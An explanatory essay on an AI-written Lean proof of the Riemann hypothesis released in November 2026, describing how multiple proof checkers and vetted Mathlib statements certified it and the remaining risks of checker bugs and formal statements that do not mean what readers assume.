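On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a vote on whether it was true would have given the right answer. But a vote among the authors in a corpus could not have produced the proof, because none of them had one. Their writing could supply earlier theorems and methods for the proof to build on.

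The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check without knowing who wrote the proof or how many people believe it.

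The day after its release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
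- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded many of these checks as they ran. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Using several checkers does resemble a jury. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one checker will hopefully not be in another. However, AI systems became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and a flaw in Lean's own logic could affect every checker that follows it, however many there are. Breitner preferred a checker mathematically proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. He wrote one, con-leche, which was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Its guarantee depends on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics,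 being sound.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows zero as well as positive whole numbers. That makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

A correct proof can also establish less than readers expect. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that this code did, but a reader who knew only that it had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

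Confirming a statement takes far less work than checking 17 million lines of proof, but the amount varies. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is already in a library that experts have vetted. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, requires more work because the proof by the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.
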